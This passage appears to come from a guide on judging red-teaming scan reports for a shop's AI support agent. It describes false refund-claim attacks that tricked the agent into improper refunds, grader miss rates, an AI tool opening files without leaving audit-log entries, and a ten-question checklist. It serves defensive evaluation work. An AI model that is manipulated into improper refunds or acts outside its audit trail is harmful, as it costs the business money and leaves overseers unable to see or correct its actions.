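The £3,000 figure depends on somebody reading the log and on the log being complete. Microsoft's 2026 report describes how outside researchers found that Copilot could open files without leaving an entry in the main audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million records from a second logging system and found no evidence of harm to customers. The shop also has a second record, its payment provider's list of refunds. Comparing that list with the agent's log every week would reveal refunds missing from the log.

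Staff should also check some refunds that look normal. If 2 percent of refunds are improper, a random sample of 50 has a 64 percent chance of including at least one. Three weekly samples raise the chance to 95 percent. Unlike the scan, these samples come from real customers, including dishonest ones.

When staff or customers report an improper refund, somebody should have the authority to switch off automatic refunds immediately. The engineers can then reproduce the attack, fix the fault, try variants of the attack, and add them to the tests for every later release. The shop also has to add the incident to the safety case. If the agent ever pays £1,200 in a day, the claim about the £1,000 limit is false, and the shop should withdraw it and tell the customers who relied on it.

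### Two summaries of one scan

The shop wants to put a paragraph about its second scan on its website. The marketing department's draft overclaims:

> The shop's AI support agent has passed comprehensive red teaming. None of 300 simulated attacks succeeded, and the results map to the OWASP Top 10. The agent is secure against prompt injection and complies fully with the refund policy.

The evidence supports something more like this:

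> In November 2026 the shop scanned a test copy of version 14 of its support agent with 300 false refund claims, made from 15 templates. The grader flagged six replies, and a reviewer found no improper refund among them. Nobody read the other 294, and the grader misses about 30 percent of successful attacks. Before repairs, about 44 attacks in the same scan succeeded. Five of 15 new templates that the engineers hadn't seen still worked. The shop hasn't tested instructions hidden in emails or hired an adaptive attacker. Its payment service limits automatic refunds to £1,000 in any 24 hours, whatever the agent requests.

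| In the first summary | Why the second differs |
|---|---|
| "passed comprehensive red teaming" | The shop ran a scan, which covers a small part of a red-teaming exercise |
| "None of 300 simulated attacks succeeded" | The 300 attempts retell 15 stories, and the grader may have missed successes. The true rate for such attacks could be as high as roughly 14 percent |
| "map to the OWASP Top 10" | The mapping adds no evidence, so the second summary omits it |
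| "secure against prompt injection" | Every attack was a customer's false claim, and none was an instruction planted in other text |
| "complies fully with the refund policy" | Five new templates won refunds that the policy forbids |
| No version or date | The result applies only to the version tested |
| No earlier result | The 44 earlier successes show that the attacks could work, which makes the clean result more believable |
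| No limit on losses | The cap holds even if the scan missed something |

The second summary is less flattering, but a careful customer should find it more reassuring because the first leaves out the shop's two best pieces of evidence, the earlier successes and the payment limit.

### Ten questions before relying on a report

Feffer and colleagues wrote a set of questions for people planning red-teaming exercises. The questions below are for a buyer, regulator or board member who has a scan report and a decision to make. A stopping answer means that the report can't support the decision, not that the system is unsafe.

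| Question | Stop relying on the report if the answer is |
|---|---|
| 1. What harm does the report rule out, and by what kind of attacker? | "It shows the system is safe" |
| 2. Is the tested version the one in use, with the same tools and data? | "No", "we tested the model on its own" or "we don't know" |
| 3. Did an honest request work in the test copy, and have these attacks ever worked on a weaker version? | "We didn't check" |
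| 4. Which ways into the system did the attacks use? | A list that omits a route the decision depends on, such as incoming email |
| 5. How many planted faults did the scan find with these settings? | "We haven't tried, but coverage is complete" |
| 6. What share of real successes does the grader catch? | "We don't know", when nobody has read the unflagged replies |
| 7. How many different attacks were there, and how many attempts at each? | A percentage with no counts |
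| 8. Has anyone attacked this version while adapting to its replies? | "No", if the system has to withstand determined attackers |
| 9. What is the most an attacker can gain if an attack works, and what enforces that limit? | "The model's instructions forbid it" |
| 10. May we see the earlier scans and have someone else repeat a sample of this one? | "No", with no independent tester who has done so |
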